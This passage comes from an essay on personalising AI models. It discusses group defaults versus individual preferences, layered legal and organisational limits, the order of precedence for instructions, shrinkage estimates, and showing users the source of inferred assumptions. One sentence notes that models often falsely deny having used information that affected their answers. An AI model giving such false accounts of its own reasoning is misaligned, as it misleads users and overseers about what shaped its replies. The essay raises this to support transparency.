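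Other systems, such as PROPER, adapt a model to a group before adapting it to a person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* includes PROPER in a list of personalisation systems and objects that none of their developers measured whether the systems preserved differences within a group. That seems the most important thing to measure when a method adapts to a group first.

### Limits on what a user can choose

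The arithmetic doesn't determine how much users should be able to change. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three layers of rules, with outer layers overriding inner ones. The outermost layer is law, which rules out, for example, a model personalised to incite genocide. Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits, which may reflect ethics, community norms or profit. Users can adapt the model within those limits.

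An earlier version of the proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), also makes the company that provides the model responsible for enforcing the legal limits. Either that company or the one that builds the application can add optional rules. These can be prohibitions or requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on contentious topics.

In the case of the job offer, the proposal makes the country's laws binding on the assistant whatever she says, but leaves its customs out of the legal layer. Kirk and colleagues count assumptions based on geography or demographics as a risk, because they may put people into categories without their consent. Their concern about effort, however, is a reason to use such assumptions, because minority communities may have more of a technology's defaults to change.

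The proposal is incomplete on group defaults because it specifies who may limit a user's choice but not what the assistant should do before she chooses. An organisation could fill this gap with a regional default that she can change or a requirement that she cannot, as with OpenAI's authority levels.

### Orders of precedence

The table below shows how the possible orders differ in two conflicts. In the first column, the woman has a standing instruction to leave her parents out of career advice, but today she keeps mentioning how guilty she feels. In the second, the company has put a regional default about parents into a system message, and she asks the assistant to disregard her parents' views.

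| Order | Standing instruction and today's hints | Regional default and her request |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything as evidence | A compromise between them | Mostly her request |
| Authority, then explicit over implicit, then later over earlier | The instruction holds | The default wins, read plainly |
| Law, then organisation, then user | Not settled | The default wins if it is a requirement |
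| Within legal and safety limits: current request, standing instruction, inference, group default, general default | The instruction holds | Her request wins |

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarised the February 2025 version as ranking instructions by authority. If two instructions have equal authority, explicit ones override implicit ones, and the assistant considers their dates only after that. These tie-breakers would explain why the assistant asks a question when a user requests a lava cake despite a standing instruction, since the request cancels that instruction only by implication.

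The last order in the table suits the woman best in both conflicts, but applying it strictly would mean that a single cue replaced the group mean completely. The estimate would then have an expected squared error of 4 across her compatriots, no better than the group mean alone, while mixing the two gives 2. The shrinkage rule is therefore better than ranking for combining two guesses. Ranking is better when a guess conflicts with her own statement, because mixing them would barely improve the estimate and would take some control away from her.

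An assistant could combine the approaches by weighing its guesses against one another and setting them all aside when the user clearly states a preference. The standing instruction would then still apply despite her remarks about guilt, although those remarks might justify asking whether she still wants it. This is compatible with OpenAI's rule on inferred preferences, as long as the company words its regional defaults so that users can override them.

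### Showing the source and letting the user change it

The user can object to a guess only if she knows about it. Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when a reply is based on inference instead of an explicit statement, and let users correct what the system inferred. For the job offer, a short line beneath the reply would be enough, such as "Based on your instruction from March", "Guessed from your questions about rents" or "Based on views common in your country". Tapping the line could let her change the assumption for this reply, change it permanently or remove it.

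The line should come from the software's own record of what it put into the model's input, since models often generate false denials that they used information that affected their answers. The record shows that the model received the regional default, but not whether the default changed the reply. The developer can check this by generating the reply again without the default and comparing the two. Doing this for every message would roughly double the cost, so a company might do it only for a sample, or when a user asks.

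A system that keeps an explicit estimate can more easily explain where it came from. With one cue, the software can show her that half of the 5 came from her question and half from her country. Arcanjo and colleagues' method also expresses trade-offs in terms a person can check. A commuter can say that she wouldn't pay 40 francs to save an hour, whereas few people could correct a coefficient in a choice model.

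This kind of display can be compatible with OpenAI's rules, which Mowshowitz summarises as asking the model to work context in silently or naturally where possible. In an example that Clubic reports, a user wants a birthday invitation for his friend Leo, who recently stopped drinking. The model suggests ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention Leo's sobriety. A note in the invitation about why it left out the bar would draw attention to Leo's sobriety. But the line about sources can sit outside the invitation, where only the user sees it and can check what the model relied on.

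To remove an assumption, the software has to change the model's input as well as the label. A model that reads a group profile together with a person's own values may not weigh them as the shrinkage rule would. In the small GPT-5.1 trial in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, adding the person's values made the answers more typical of the group. So when the woman moves the slider to 3, it is safer for the software to delete the line about her country from the input it uses for advice on family matters. It can keep her location for the emergency number.
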